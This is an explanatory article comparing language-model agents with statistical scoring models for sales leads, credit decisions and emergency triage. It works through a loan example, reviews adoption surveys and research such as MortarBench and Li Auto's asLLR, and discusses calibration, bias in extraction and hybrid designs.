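# Language-model agents in place of scoring models for sales leads, credit and medical triage

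## How scoring models decide and what changes with an agent

A scoring model is a statistical model that learns from past cases with known outcomes and gives each new case a probability or score. Sales teams use these models to rank prospective customers, lenders use them to estimate who will fail to repay, and hospitals use them to help sort patients by urgency. Somebody picks a cut-off that turns the score into an action, such as refusing a loan.

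A language-model agent runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It gathers information, may use tools such as a calculator or a database, and works through several steps to reach a decision or recommendation. It can read letters, bank statements and nurses' notes, which most scoring models can't take as input. Lenders, hospitals and sales departments can now replace the scoring model with an agent, or keep the model and use the agent only for related tasks.

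### A loan application and a scoring model

Suppose a freelance translator asks for a personal loan of $15,000. (The applicant and all the numbers are invented, and real models use many more inputs.)

The lender starts with perhaps 200,000 old loans. For each one it has features, which are the facts it knew when the borrower applied, and a label, which is the outcome the model must learn to predict. Here the label is whether the borrower defaulted, and the lender has to define default precisely, for example as falling 90 days behind within two years. Training finds the feature weights that make the model's probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

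A common design, logistic regression, adds up the weighted features and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. With just two features it might look like this:

z = −3.8 + 3 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 0.7 × (late payments in the past two years)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The translator earns $4,000 a month and, according to the credit file, pays $1,600 a month on existing debts, for a ratio of 0.40. The translator also has one late payment. So z = −3.8 + 1.2 + 0.7 = −1.9, and the probability is about 13%. Newer scoring models, such as those lenders build with the program XGBoost, replace the weighted sum with hundreds of small decision trees, but they still turn a fixed row of features into one number.

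The threshold is the score at which the decision changes, and the lender sets it based on what a default costs and what a good loan earns. If this lender refuses everyone above 10%, it refuses the translator.

Two years later the lender can compare its predictions with what happened, but only for the loans it made. It refused the translator, so nobody learns whether the translator would have repaid. Lenders can reduce this gap but not eliminate it. Some, for example, approve a few randomly chosen applicants above the threshold to see whether they repay.

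The comparison measures calibration and ranking accuracy. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of the applicants given a 10% chance of default should default. Ranking accuracy, which researchers usually report as AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

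A model can rank applicants well but estimate their probabilities badly. Halving every probability in the example doesn't change the order of the applicants, so the AUC stays the same. But the translator's estimated probability of default falls to 6.5%, which is below the threshold, so the translator gets the loan. This error would hardly matter to a sales team that phones the top hundred names on its list, but a lender would approve people it meant to refuse.

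In discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as a lender would by putting sex into the formula above. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. Refusing everyone whose credit file is less than five years old mentions no protected trait, yet it could turn away a far larger share of recent immigrants than of other applicants, and the lender would have to show that the rule is justified. An auditor can start checking a scoring model for both problems by reading its list of features, rerunning it on every past applicant and counting the refusals in each group.

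### The same application and an agent

The mortgage agent at TD Bank Group, a large Canadian bank, classifies the client's documents, extracts the key information, calculates income and checks the figures against some of the bank's policy requirements, according to TD (2026). It also checks consents and looks for discrepancies, then writes a short memo for the underwriters, the employees who decide on loans.

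An agent for the translator's loan could start in the same way, then open the bank statements. It finds that car loan payments of $600 a month stopped in March, although the credit file still lists the debt. It asks the translator for proof and receives a letter from the car lender. The agent uses a calculator to recompute the ratio and gets 0.25 instead of 0.40. It searches the lender's policy for the rule on freelance income. Then it recommends approval, noting that the income is irregular but steady over three years, the one late payment is isolated, and the debts are lower than the file indicates.

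This is an improvement on the car loan, but it comes with other changes. The scoring model gets the same features for every applicant, whereas the agent works from whatever it finds and may ask the next person quite different questions. The agent also hasn't been fitted to this lender's 200,000 loans. Its underlying language model learned from an enormous amount of general text, and further training made it follow instructions. That text includes plenty about credit, but no one can look up the weight the model gives to a late payment.

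The agent also differs in its output, which is prose, though it will give a probability if the lender asks for one. The lender has no reason to treat the agent's "13%" like the formula's 13% until someone has compared many of the agent's estimates with actual defaults. There may also no longer be a threshold, since "recommend approval" implies that the risk is acceptable without stating what level would have been too high.

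Most published tests examine a single call to a language model, with one prompt, one answer and no tools or follow-up questions. For example, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), an audit of mortgage decisions, gave four small open models eight facts about each application and a list of nine standard denial reasons, and asked for an approval or a denial. The facts included income, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio, but no credit score. A human underwriter would get the score, and an agent with the right tools could too, but the models had to decide without it. Applying findings from single calls to deployed agents therefore takes some care, because an agent's extra steps might correct errors that a single call makes or add new ones.

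### Lead scoring, credit and triage

The loan example applies only imperfectly to sales and hospitals, because the settings differ in what the score predicts, how soon anyone finds out whether it was right, and who is harmed when it was wrong.

| Setting | What the score predicts | When the outcome becomes known | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead scoring | Whether a prospective customer (a "lead") will buy | Weeks to months later, when the deal closes or goes cold | Mostly the seller, through wasted calls and missed sales |
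| Credit | Whether a borrower will default | Months to years later, and only for approved loans | Lender and borrower after a default; the applicant after a mistaken refusal |
| Triage | How urgently a patient needs care | Partly within hours or days, sometimes never | The patient if the urgency is too low; other waiting patients if it is too high |

Lead scoring is the most forgiving of the three uses, because a purchase is a real event with a date and a bad score usually wastes some of the seller's time. But salespeople call the leads with high scores, and people who get a call are more likely to buy. This skews the data, since a high score can help cause the purchase it predicts. The stakes are higher when the product is a loan or an insurance policy, because the ranking then affects who hears about the offer.

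When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse assigns a level of urgency. In the United States, this is often done with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 for the most urgent to 5 for the least. A patient given a lower urgency than the case requires (undertriage) can die in the waiting room as a result. Overtriage, which means assigning too high an urgency, uses up beds and staff that another patient may need more.

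Developers usually train and test triage systems against the level the nurse chose, which is a clinician's judgement rather than an outcome. A system that agrees with the nurses in nine cases out of ten has shown that it can imitate them, including their mistakes. Developers could instead use later events, such as admission to intensive care or death within a few days, but treatment changes those outcomes. A patient whom the nurse correctly rates as level 1, and whom the doctors then save, can look in the outcome data like someone who was never in much danger. Credit has a milder version of this problem, since a lender can also step in when a borrower starts to struggle, but a default is still a recorded event rather than someone's judgement.

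### Three ways to divide the work

A firm that brings in a language model still has to choose how much of the decision to give it. It can do this in three main ways, and the result for the translator's application differs slightly in each.

The firm can drop the scoring model and have the language model turn the file into a probability, a grade or a bare "approve". The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues tests the simplest form of this arrangement, a single call to the language model. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025), a review of 60 papers, cites work that reports success with GPT models in credit scoring where a lender has few past cases to learn from. Under this arrangement, the translator gets the loan on the strength of the written judgement alone.

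Or the firm can give the agent a scoring model as one of its tools and let it override the result. If the model returns 13% and the agent finds that the car loan no longer exists, the agent can recommend approval despite the score. Human loan officers have long overridden scores in the same way, and the test for both is whether their overrides do better on average than the score would have done. This is hard because, even with a good reason to think that 13% is too high, the agent still has to guess by how much.

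In a hybrid arrangement, the scoring model produces the score, and the language model gathers the inputs, explains the result or handles exceptions, such as a file with too many gaps to score. Here the language model corrects the ratio from 0.40 to 0.25 and passes the row back to the formula. This gives z = −3.8 + 0.75 + 0.7 = −2.35 and a probability of about 8.7%, which is under the threshold. The translator gets the loan, this time based on a number that the lender can compare with its own history. Some of the research that Golec and AlabdulJalil review works this way, though in research pipelines rather than deployed agents. In one design, BERT, an early language model, derives risk indicators from text, and a tree-based scoring model combines them with the other features.

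The hybrid arrangement, in which the language model only prepares the decision, is probably safer in some respects, but the model's preparation can still determine the outcome. If the model misreads a bank statement and enters 0.25 where 0.40 was correct, the formula will approve the application with no sign of an error. A memo that leaves something out can mislead a human underwriter in the same way.

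### How far replacement has gone

Credit has the best evidence on adoption, but that evidence is still rather poor, partly because the vocabulary is unclear. Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn in *An agentic bank?* that claims of AI adoption in banking should be treated with caution because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on investment.

In 2026, the share of financial firms that reported using agents was 41%, 52% or 80%, depending on the survey.

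The highest figure comes from Britain, where the central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority survey the firms they regulate. In the previous round, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms already used AI, and foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) made up 17% of all uses. The Financial Times published the main results of the new round, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and the Chinese news site Phoenix relayed them in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). About 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. These figures are self-reported by about 100 firms. A firm whose agent only summarises meetings would presumably count towards the 80%, so the 2% is a better indication of how far agents are replacing existing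 systems, though it covers every kind of task and not just lending.

The figure of 52% comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which draws on 352 fintechs and traditional financial institutions, as well as vendors and regulators. More than half of the firms in that 52% were still running pilots. In the same survey, 54% of firms used AI in credit risk and underwriting, again including pilots. But "AI" here includes ordinary machine learning, which 75% of the firms use, so the 54% would count a bank that has run a machine-learning scorecard for ten years as well as one that recently handed its loan files to a language model.

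The research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 bank executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026, with sponsorship from SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that 10% said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their bank, and 76% expected this within five years. From the same survey, Gibson's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) gives 82% for generative AI in decision-making and 41% for agentic AI. The 10% is not a count of banks where a language model decides, because the wording also covers scoring models with automatic thresholds, which have made autonomous credit decisions for decades. The 76% is a forecast by people whose own banks mostly haven't done it yet. Asked what held them back, 79% named a lack of trust in the quality of their data and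 77% named regulatory or compliance concerns.

Accounts from individual banks are clearer, and they describe agents that assist staff. TD announced its language-model mortgage agent in May 2026 as a "new autonomous AI model". By the bank's own early figures, the agent cut the average time for preparing a memo from 15 hours to under three minutes. TD also says that the results are more accurate, but gives no number. The headline of Crosman (2026), *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, suggests faster decisions, but the article describes an agent that gathers missing documents and verifies data. *TD Bank Just Cut Mortgage Paperwork From 15 Hours to 3 Minutes* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) notes that a TD employee still makes the final decision. For car loans, by contrast, TD's *Our Strategy* says that its car-finance arm has an automated decision platform that uses machine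 learning for credit adjudication.

First Internet Bank, in Indiana, is a similar case. Its agents cut the compliance review of government-backed small-business loans from 8–10 hours to less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). This speeds up the review but doesn't change how the bank decides who gets credit.

PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) comes closest to reporting that agents have replaced scoring models. It describes banks that let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. But the AI doing the scoring could be either an agent or a scoring model, and drafting memos only assists the decision. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) also reports that banks are extending AI to credit underwriting.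 US supervisors have begun asking banks to map where they use AI in lending, which suggests that the supervisors don't have a full picture either. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs the software vendor Taktile, told Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, that agents shouldn't make every financial decision and that firms still need rules, testing and human review.

None of the banks named in these accounts says that a language model approves or refuses its loans. Some lenders may well let one do so without advertising it. But as of late 2026, the documented uses are of language models assisting with credit work, and they are mostly still only expected to replace scoring models.

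There is much less evidence about lead scoring. The Cambridge survey found that 67% of financial firms were using or piloting AI in sales, customer management and outreach. But that category includes drafting emails as well as ranking leads, and it doesn't separate scoring models from language models. The survey also leaves out companies outside finance. Replacement may have gone furthest in sales, where a bad score does little harm and bank examiners don't review it, but this is a guess. A vendor's announcement that its agent "qualifies leads" is little evidence for it, since the phrase fits all three arrangements.

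Evidence on adoption is even weaker for triage. These surveys all cover the financial industry, so they give no figures for emergency departments, and a language model's high score on written patient cases doesn't show how many hospitals use one for triage.

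## The case for keeping a scoring model in charge

Bank supervisors made the case for scoring models decades ago, when the alternative was a loan officer's judgement. OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the US supervisor of national banks, said scores are fast and cheap and help a bank apply its criteria consistently. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter that the US deposit insurer wrote for its examiners in 2007, calls properly designed models "usually more reliable than subjective or judgmental methods". People who want to keep the scoring model in charge now make much the same case against agents, whose written assessments look more like a loan officer's than a formula's.

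### A number with a track record

The translator's 13% summarises what happened to similar past borrowers, and if it is wrong, the lender can find out and correct it.

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) trained an XGBoost model on loans that the online lender Lending Club made from 2007 to 2016, then tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. The model's raw default probabilities were far too high, probably because the training gave extra weight to defaults, which are rarer than repayments. They missed the observed default rates by about 29 percentage points on average. A simple correction fitted to known outcomes cut this error to about 6 points without changing the order of the applicants.

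The corrected model is still fairly weak. Its AUC is 0.71, and the mean squared error of its probabilities is only 4% lower than that of giving every applicant the average default rate for 2018. Of the loans it flagged as likely defaults, 74% were repaid. Defenders of scoring models can accept this because the lender knows how weak the model is and can set its threshold and prices accordingly.

A fixed formula also gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, so someone who didn't build it can check it. The FDIC chapter calls for an independent reviewer to test the model before the bank uses it. Afterwards the bank should compare actual defaults with the forecasts and check whether new applicants still resemble the old ones. These checks have to continue because scores lose predictive power as the economy and the customers change. But the formula doesn't change between checks,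 whereas an agent can change whenever its vendor updates the language model.

A scoring model's inputs are also easy to list. Tiwari's model has 18, which an examiner can read in a minute. An agent's input could be everything in the file, including the applicant's name.

*Large Language Models for Credit Risk*, a textbook chapter, states, "The LLM is not the decisioner." It proposes that language models extract facts, look up policies and draft letters, while a scoring model trained on known outcomes estimates the risk of default.

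### Rudin's argument for readable models

Part of this case comes from an older dispute about machine learning. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to using a "black box", a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow, and adding a second model to explain it. She argued for using models that people can read directly.

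Rudin argues that black boxes are often no more accurate than models people can read when the data are a table of meaningful features. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use and that needs more than 130 factors. In Rudin's work on New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find mistakes in the data.

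Rudin also argues that an explanation added to a black-box model can't be fully faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. People also often have to combine a score with a fact that the model lacks, which is hard if they can't see what the score already includes. With the translator's two-feature formula, anyone who learns that the car loan is gone can recalculate the score.

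Rudin suggested banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

This argument applies only partly to agents. It is strongest for data in tables, while the main attraction of an agent is that it can read documents nobody has turned into a table. The argument also counts against many scoring models, so a lender that keeps one in charge may still have a model that nobody can read. Tiwari's system, for example, has hundreds of decision trees and explains them with SHAP, a method that gives each feature a share of the prediction. Rudin rejects this kind of added explanation.

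### The hybrid arrangement step by step

Few defenders of scoring models want to ban language models altogether. The hybrid arrangement gives them most of the work around the score:

1. An agent gathers the application, credit file and bank statements. It fills in a fixed list of features and records where it found each value.
2. The scoring model turns that row into a probability, which is 8.7% for the translator once the car loan is gone.
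3. Policy rules compare the probability with the threshold and apply any other limits, such as a maximum loan for a given income. The result is approve, refuse or refer.
4. A language model drafts the explanation from the features and rules that produced the result. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) also favours this limited role.
5. A person decides the referred cases and handles appeals.

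*An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes* is a paper from the University of Edinburgh's credit conference by Quirini, Guerra and Mariani, of the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena and the credit bureau Experian. It describes a conventional system that combines a risk score, an affordability index, yes-or-no rules about the applicant's past behaviour and an estimate of the loan's expected profit. The system then marks the application green for approval, red for rejection or yellow for manual review.

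The system then sends the decision and its supporting figures to a language model, which searches a library of laws and bank policies, checks the decision against what it finds, and drafts an explanation. In the paper's example, repayments would take 33% of the applicant's income and the bank would expect to lose €640, so the request falls outside the limits in the bank's policy. If the search finds no adequate source, the language model must abstain and pass the case to a person.

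The paper describes a design but gives no test results, so it can't show how often the language model would miss a breach of policy. It is also unclear how much power the language model has. The paper first says the added layer "does not alter the original decision logic", but later lists "refining the outcome" among its tasks. Even if the model can only flag decisions for revision, it affects which applicants get a second look.

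Tiwari's prototype is stricter. Its agents direct requests to the right component and assemble the evidence, but they can't change the probability, and a person makes the decision. The agents routed 43 of 45 test requests correctly, though Tiwari checked the complete workflow on only one applicant.

Both systems start with data that is already organized. Neither uses a language model to work out someone's income from a bank statement, so they leave out the first step, preparing the data, where an agent has the most influence over the score.

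In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) tested extraction followed by fixed rules, though not in lending. One call to a language model extracted the facts from a request, and a logic program then applied the policy. On airline baggage fees, three of the four language models reached 94% to 100% accuracy this way, and the smallest reached 61%. None got above 38% when it had to read the policy and work out the answer itself. But the advantage disappeared for rules about workplace conduct, where most of the difficulty lies in judging what happened.

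### How a misread income changes the decision

With one late payment, the translator's formula reaches the 10% threshold at a debt-to-income ratio of about 0.30. The translator now earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,000 on debts, a ratio of 0.25. Suppose one client, who has an Arabic name, pays $900 of that income each month, and the agent mistakes the payments for gifts from family abroad and leaves them out of the translator's income.

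Another applicant also earns $4,000 and has one late payment, but actually owes $1,600 a month. This time the agent counts $1,500 of transfers from the applicant's own savings as income.

| Applicant | Income entered | Debt-to-income ratio | Probability of default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator, read correctly | $4,000 | 0.25 | 8.7% | Approve |
| Translator, client left out | $3,100 | 0.32 | 10.6% | Refuse |
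| Second applicant, read correctly | $4,000 | 0.40 | 13.0% | Refuse |
| Second applicant, savings counted | $5,500 | 0.29 | 9.7% | Approve |

The agent has reversed both decisions without making a recommendation. The lender would struggle to find the cause with its usual checks, which compare forecasts with outcomes and don't include the bank statement. The translator was refused, so there is no outcome to compare. If enough applicants like the second one default, the formula will appear to underestimate risk, and the lender may adjust the formula when it should fix the agent.

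Such misreadings are common in tests. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models synthetic bank statements and mortgage application data, with questions based on those users had asked a working loan assistant. The best model scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. Its score rose to 83.6% when the researchers had it rate its confidence in each transaction and kept only those it rated highest. The study tested prompted calls rather than a deployed agent, and the statements were clean data, so the results don't include errors from reading scans. Tidalwave, a lending-software firm, helped fund the work.

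The client's Arabic name in the example could plausibly matter. Toles and colleagues added deposits from people with various names and asked models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models picked 15.7% of the deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names. A scoring model with no feature for ethnicity could still treat applicants differently by ethnicity if a language model with this bias supplied its income figures.

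Running the extraction again would probably catch few of these errors. When the best model got one version of a question wrong, it got a second version with different documents wrong 76% of the time, compared with 7% when it had got the first one right. Asking several models doesn't guarantee a correction either. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) cites a check of 220 company filings for which four language models had all recorded no financial limit. Fuller readings found a limit in 16 of the filings, and every miss came from a rule in the software that the four models shared.

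A document's layout can also affect how accurately tools extract its data. In *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of small-business credit in Malaysia, one extraction tool scored only 40–70% on most fields, such as account holder and date, for one bank's multi-column statements. Most tools extracted data from two other banks' statements almost perfectly.

A lender that wants the hybrid arrangement therefore has to validate the agent and the formula together. It can have staff reread a random sample of files, including refusals, and compare the agent's errors across groups. It should repeat this whenever the language model changes, because the formula's weights were right for incomes as the old process measured them. Using fewer inputs also reduces the chance of an error. Rudin points out that if each of COMPAS's 130-odd entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, more than half of the completed forms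 will contain one. At the same error rate, about one application in six would contain an error if the model had 18 inputs.

US rules don't clearly make this joint check part of a bank's routine. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers scoring models and lists the quality of their inputs as a source of risk, but it excludes generative and agentic AI.

### Which questions the agent asks

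An agent can also change the score by asking one applicant for more evidence than another. The translator got under the threshold only because the agent asked about the car loan. If it never asks another applicant about a debt they no longer owe, that person is refused. Every figure in that applicant's file matches its source, so rereading the documents won't reveal the problem.

By 1997, bank supervisors had noticed the same problem with human staff. According to American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, a bank could violate fair-lending rules by helping one applicant but not others improve their qualifications before the data went into the model.

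The lender could make the agent follow a fixed list of checks, such as asking about every debt with no payment in the past 60 days. That would make the treatment of applicants more equal and easier to check. It would also remove some of the agent's ability to follow up on unexpected information, which is one reason to use an agent.

### Who decides when the score can be overridden

*Managers versus Machines*, a 2022 study of commercial lending, describes a bank where a scorecard produces a preliminary rating and a loan officer adjusts it to set the final one. The bank uses the final rating in its underwriting decisions.

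An agent that can override any score would effectively decide every case, including those where it left the score alone. The OCC bulletin listed "excessive overrides" among the improper uses of scoring models and told banks to track how overrides performed. The OCC withdrew the bulletin in April 2026 as part of a wider revision of its guidance, but the reason for tracking overrides still applies.

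A lender can check an agent's overrides of the scoring model against defaults only when the agent approves the loan. Suppose an agent approves 400 applicants whom the model would have refused, with an average predicted risk of 13%. If the predictions are right and the agent adds no information to them, about 52 will default, give or take 13 by chance. If only 30 default, the agent is probably using information that the model misses. The lender can't make this comparison for applicants whom the agent refused and the model would have approved, because they received no loan.

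Leaving overrides to a person isn't a reliable fix. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which most lenders' overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. A stricter option is to allow judgement only near the threshold. The FDIC chapter describes banks that send a band of scores for further review. A lender could similarly let the agent or a person decide cases scored between, say, 8% and 12%, and use the score alone for the rest. The width of that band would largely determine how much the scoring model stays in charge.

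### What scoring models miss

People who favor letting a language model do the scoring reasonably object that a scoring model can be consistent and still leave out information that matters. Even *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* estimates that about two-thirds of the information an experienced underwriter uses is unstructured, such as letters and notes. A letter explaining that a late payment happened during a hospital stay has no effect on a formula that doesn't take it as input. In triage, a score based only on age and vital signs leaves out the patient's account of how the pain began.

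Scoring models also work less well for people with thin files, meaning little recorded credit history. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson compared US mortgage applicants' credit scores with their later defaults, using defaults on other debts, such as car loans, for applicants who were rejected. The scores predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income applicants. So a bank that applies the same formula to everyone can still make more mistakes about some groups than others.

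Training data also reflects past lending decisions, because a model learns from the people earlier lenders approved, on the terms those lenders offered. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), which studies a hybrid of scoring methods that does not include a language model, attributes much of the disparity it measures to unequal access to formal finance rather than to bias the model introduced. This may help a lender locate the problem, but it doesn't change the outcome for an applicant who is refused.

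Defenders of the scoring model can answer part of this within the hybrid arrangement. An agent could find two years of rent payments in the bank statements, and the lender could add them as a feature, fit a weight and test whether they predict repayment. That works for facts that appear in many files. The hospital letter is harder, because the lender may have too few similar cases to estimate how well such a letter predicts repayment. Either the scoring model then ignores the letter, or someone has to judge how much it should count.

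## The case for letting a language model score

A letter about a hospital stay is hard for a scoring model to use. A language model can assess it even if the lender has hardly ever received such a letter, because the model's training text contains a great deal about illness, lost income and missed payments.

People who want language models to do the scoring point out that much of the evidence about a buyer or borrower is text. Reducing a ten-minute sales call to the feature "call length: 600 seconds" discards nearly everything the customer said. Many firms also have few past cases with known outcomes. A language model's general knowledge could partly make up for both the lost detail and the shortage of past cases.

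### What text and general knowledge add

The transcript of a sales call can contain a lot of information about whether the customer will buy. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on calls in which a European telecoms firm offered its customers an electricity contract. The model predicted from the first 60 seconds of a call whether it would end in a sale, with an AUC of 0.94. The salespeople seemed to wait for the phrase "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested") before giving up, but customers said it in the first minute of only 7.4% of the failed calls.

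*Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,460 short-term loans that a Chinese bank made to small businesses. Adding the loan officers' written assessments to the tabular data improved the predictions of default, and in most cases using versions rewritten by ChatGPT improved the predictions further. A separate model trained on the loan outcomes, not ChatGPT, did the scoring. Only 60 of the borrowers defaulted, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

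*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) measured how many labelled cases a language model's general knowledge can replace. On simple tables, language models given no examples ranked cases about as well as TabPFN-3 Plus, a model designed for small tables, did with 16 labelled cases. This advantage disappeared on complex tables, but on eight industrial datasets with free-text columns the language models beat TabPFN-3 Plus with 16 cases. The tests used single calls to fairly small models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the best current models may replace more. A substitute for 16 labelled cases might help a firm launching its first product, but would hardly matter to a lender with 200,000 old loans.

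### How Li Auto's asLLR works

The most developed example is asLLR, a system from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto that ranks people who have shown interest in buying a car (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *ASLLR*). Each lead has 31 tabular features, such as average call length, and a transcript of the latest conversation with a salesperson.

The system writes all of this into one prompt and feeds it to a decoder-only language model, the design behind most chatbots, which predicts each word from the words before it. asLLR then takes the model's internal representation at the end of the prompt, a long list of numbers, and passes it to two outputs instead of generating a reply. One gives a purchase probability, p. The other gives the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" or "no" in answer to whether this customer will buy.

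Each output has its own loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce, and asLLR adds the two:

loss for a lead who bought = −ln(p) − ln(probability of "yes")

loss for a lead who didn't = −ln(1 − p) − ln(probability of "no")

Suppose a lead bought a car, but asLLR had given a purchase probability of 5% and a "yes" probability of 20%. The conversion loss is 3.0 and the question-answering loss is 1.6, for a total of 4.6. If training raises both probabilities to 50%, the total falls to 1.4. Sun and colleagues trained asLLR on about 300,000 leads and tested it on 40,000 later ones.

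The question-answering loss accounted for most of asLLR's advantage over the conventional models, even though both outputs predict the same purchase. With the conversion loss alone, asLLR overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of the training leads that didn't carry over to new ones. Its AUC was 0.7921, almost the same as the 0.7917 of DeepFM, the best of the conventional models, which were developed to predict clicks on adverts. With both losses, asLLR's AUC was 0.8081. Sun and colleagues suspect that the second loss helps the system use the language model's existing knowledge. If so, this is good evidence for the general-knowledge argument, but the extra loss may simply have limited the overfitting.

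The paper's headline figures are an AUC of 0.8127 and a gain of 0.0231 over conventional estimators. The AUC excludes the roughly 15% of leads with no recorded conversation, while the conventional models' figures include them. The paper also measures the gain against AutoInt, a conventional model that did slightly worse than DeepFM. On the full set of leads, asLLR beat DeepFM by 0.0164.

The gap shrinks to 0.0105 if DeepFM receives asLLR's representation of the conversation as an extra input. A conventional scoring model can therefore get about a third of the benefit by using the language model only to process the text. These differences are somewhat uncertain because the test set contains fewer than 600 buyers. The standard error of each AUC is about 0.01 by a rough calculation, although some of the error cancels out when two models score the same leads.

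### How HPRO learns from leads that didn't buy

Fewer than 2% of Li Auto's leads buy a car. Someone who took a test drive and then bought elsewhere gets the same label, "no purchase", as someone who glanced at the website. *Rethinking Sales Lead Scoring with LLM-Based Hierarchical Preference Ranking* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends asLLR with HPRO, a training method that uses intermediate steps such as test drives.

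They consider general-purpose language models ill-suited to ranking leads, partly because such models produce text rather than comparable scores. This objection is weakened by the fact that a firm can ask for a number or read off the probability of the word "yes", though that number may not be meaningful. They also object that these models aren't aligned with the priorities of a sales process. A prompt can explain that a test drive matters more than a phone call, but the firm would still have to work out how much more.

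HPRO turns the sales records into pairs of leads, in which one lead got further than the other. It then trains the system to give that lead the higher score, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons such as chess results into ratings:

P(first lead ranks above second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂ − m)))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, and m is a margin that demands a wider gap for more important differences. The loss is −ln(P). Suppose the first lead scores 2.0 and the second 1.2, a gap of 0.8:

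| First lead compared with second | Margin | P | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a car; lost as a customer | 1.0 | 45% | 0.80 |
| Took a test drive; didn't | 0.5 | 57% | 0.55 |
| Had a long call; had a short one | 0.1 | 67% | 0.40 |

For the same gap, the loss is largest in the top row, so training pushes buyers and lost customers furthest apart. The researchers set the margins themselves to reflect business priorities.

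The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. The scores can therefore rank leads but can't serve as probabilities. A separate output estimates the chance of a purchase, but Zhang and colleagues don't report whether its estimates match actual purchase rates. HPRO also learns from calls and test drives, which depend partly on which leads the salespeople chose to pursue, so it may learn the old system's rankings along with the customers' interest.

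HPRO raised the AUC from 0.8081 to 0.8161 on the earlier dataset, and from 0.7491 to 0.7583 on a newer one with 6.14 million leads. The improvement was much larger at the top of the list. Of the top 0.1% of leads, 25.8% bought a car, compared with 18.4% without HPRO, 14.4% for a DeepFM model that had the sales stage as a feature, and 3.3% for sorting leads by stage and then by recency. This gain hardly affects AUC, which gives equal weight to every pair of a buyer and a non-buyer, including pairs far down the list that no salesperson will reach.

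### The online test

Both Li Auto papers report a live test in one Chinese province. The company divided its salespeople into two groups with similar past results. The first group received leads ranked by a conventional model. The second received leads ranked by the language-model system and converted 9.5% more leads. If the first group sold cars to 145 of every 10,000 leads, roughly the rate in the earlier dataset, the second would have sold to about 159.

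Sun and colleagues say the test lasted almost five months and credit the result to asLLR. Zhang and colleagues say it lasted 132 days and credit HPRO. The company, design and result match, and the author lists overlap, so the two papers probably describe one test, which should count only once. It is unclear which version the salespeople used.

Zhang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but neither paper gives a confidence interval, the number of salespeople or the actual sales figures. The p-value may also be too small, because one unusually good salesperson affects many leads, and a calculation that treats leads or days as independent overstates the certainty.

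Even so, this live test is the best evidence on lead scoring, because it measured how much more one group sold than another. A model can get a high AUC by finding people who would have bought without a call, which doesn't help the seller.

### MASCA's team of credit agents

*MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole credit decision to a group of prompted agents organised like a bank's credit team. Three agents prepare the file by checking the data, writing a profile of the applicant and calculating figures such as the debt-to-income ratio. Other agents then examine credit history, income and debts, while one looks for reasons to lend. An optimiser weighs the risks against the rewards, and a final agent approves or refuses the application.

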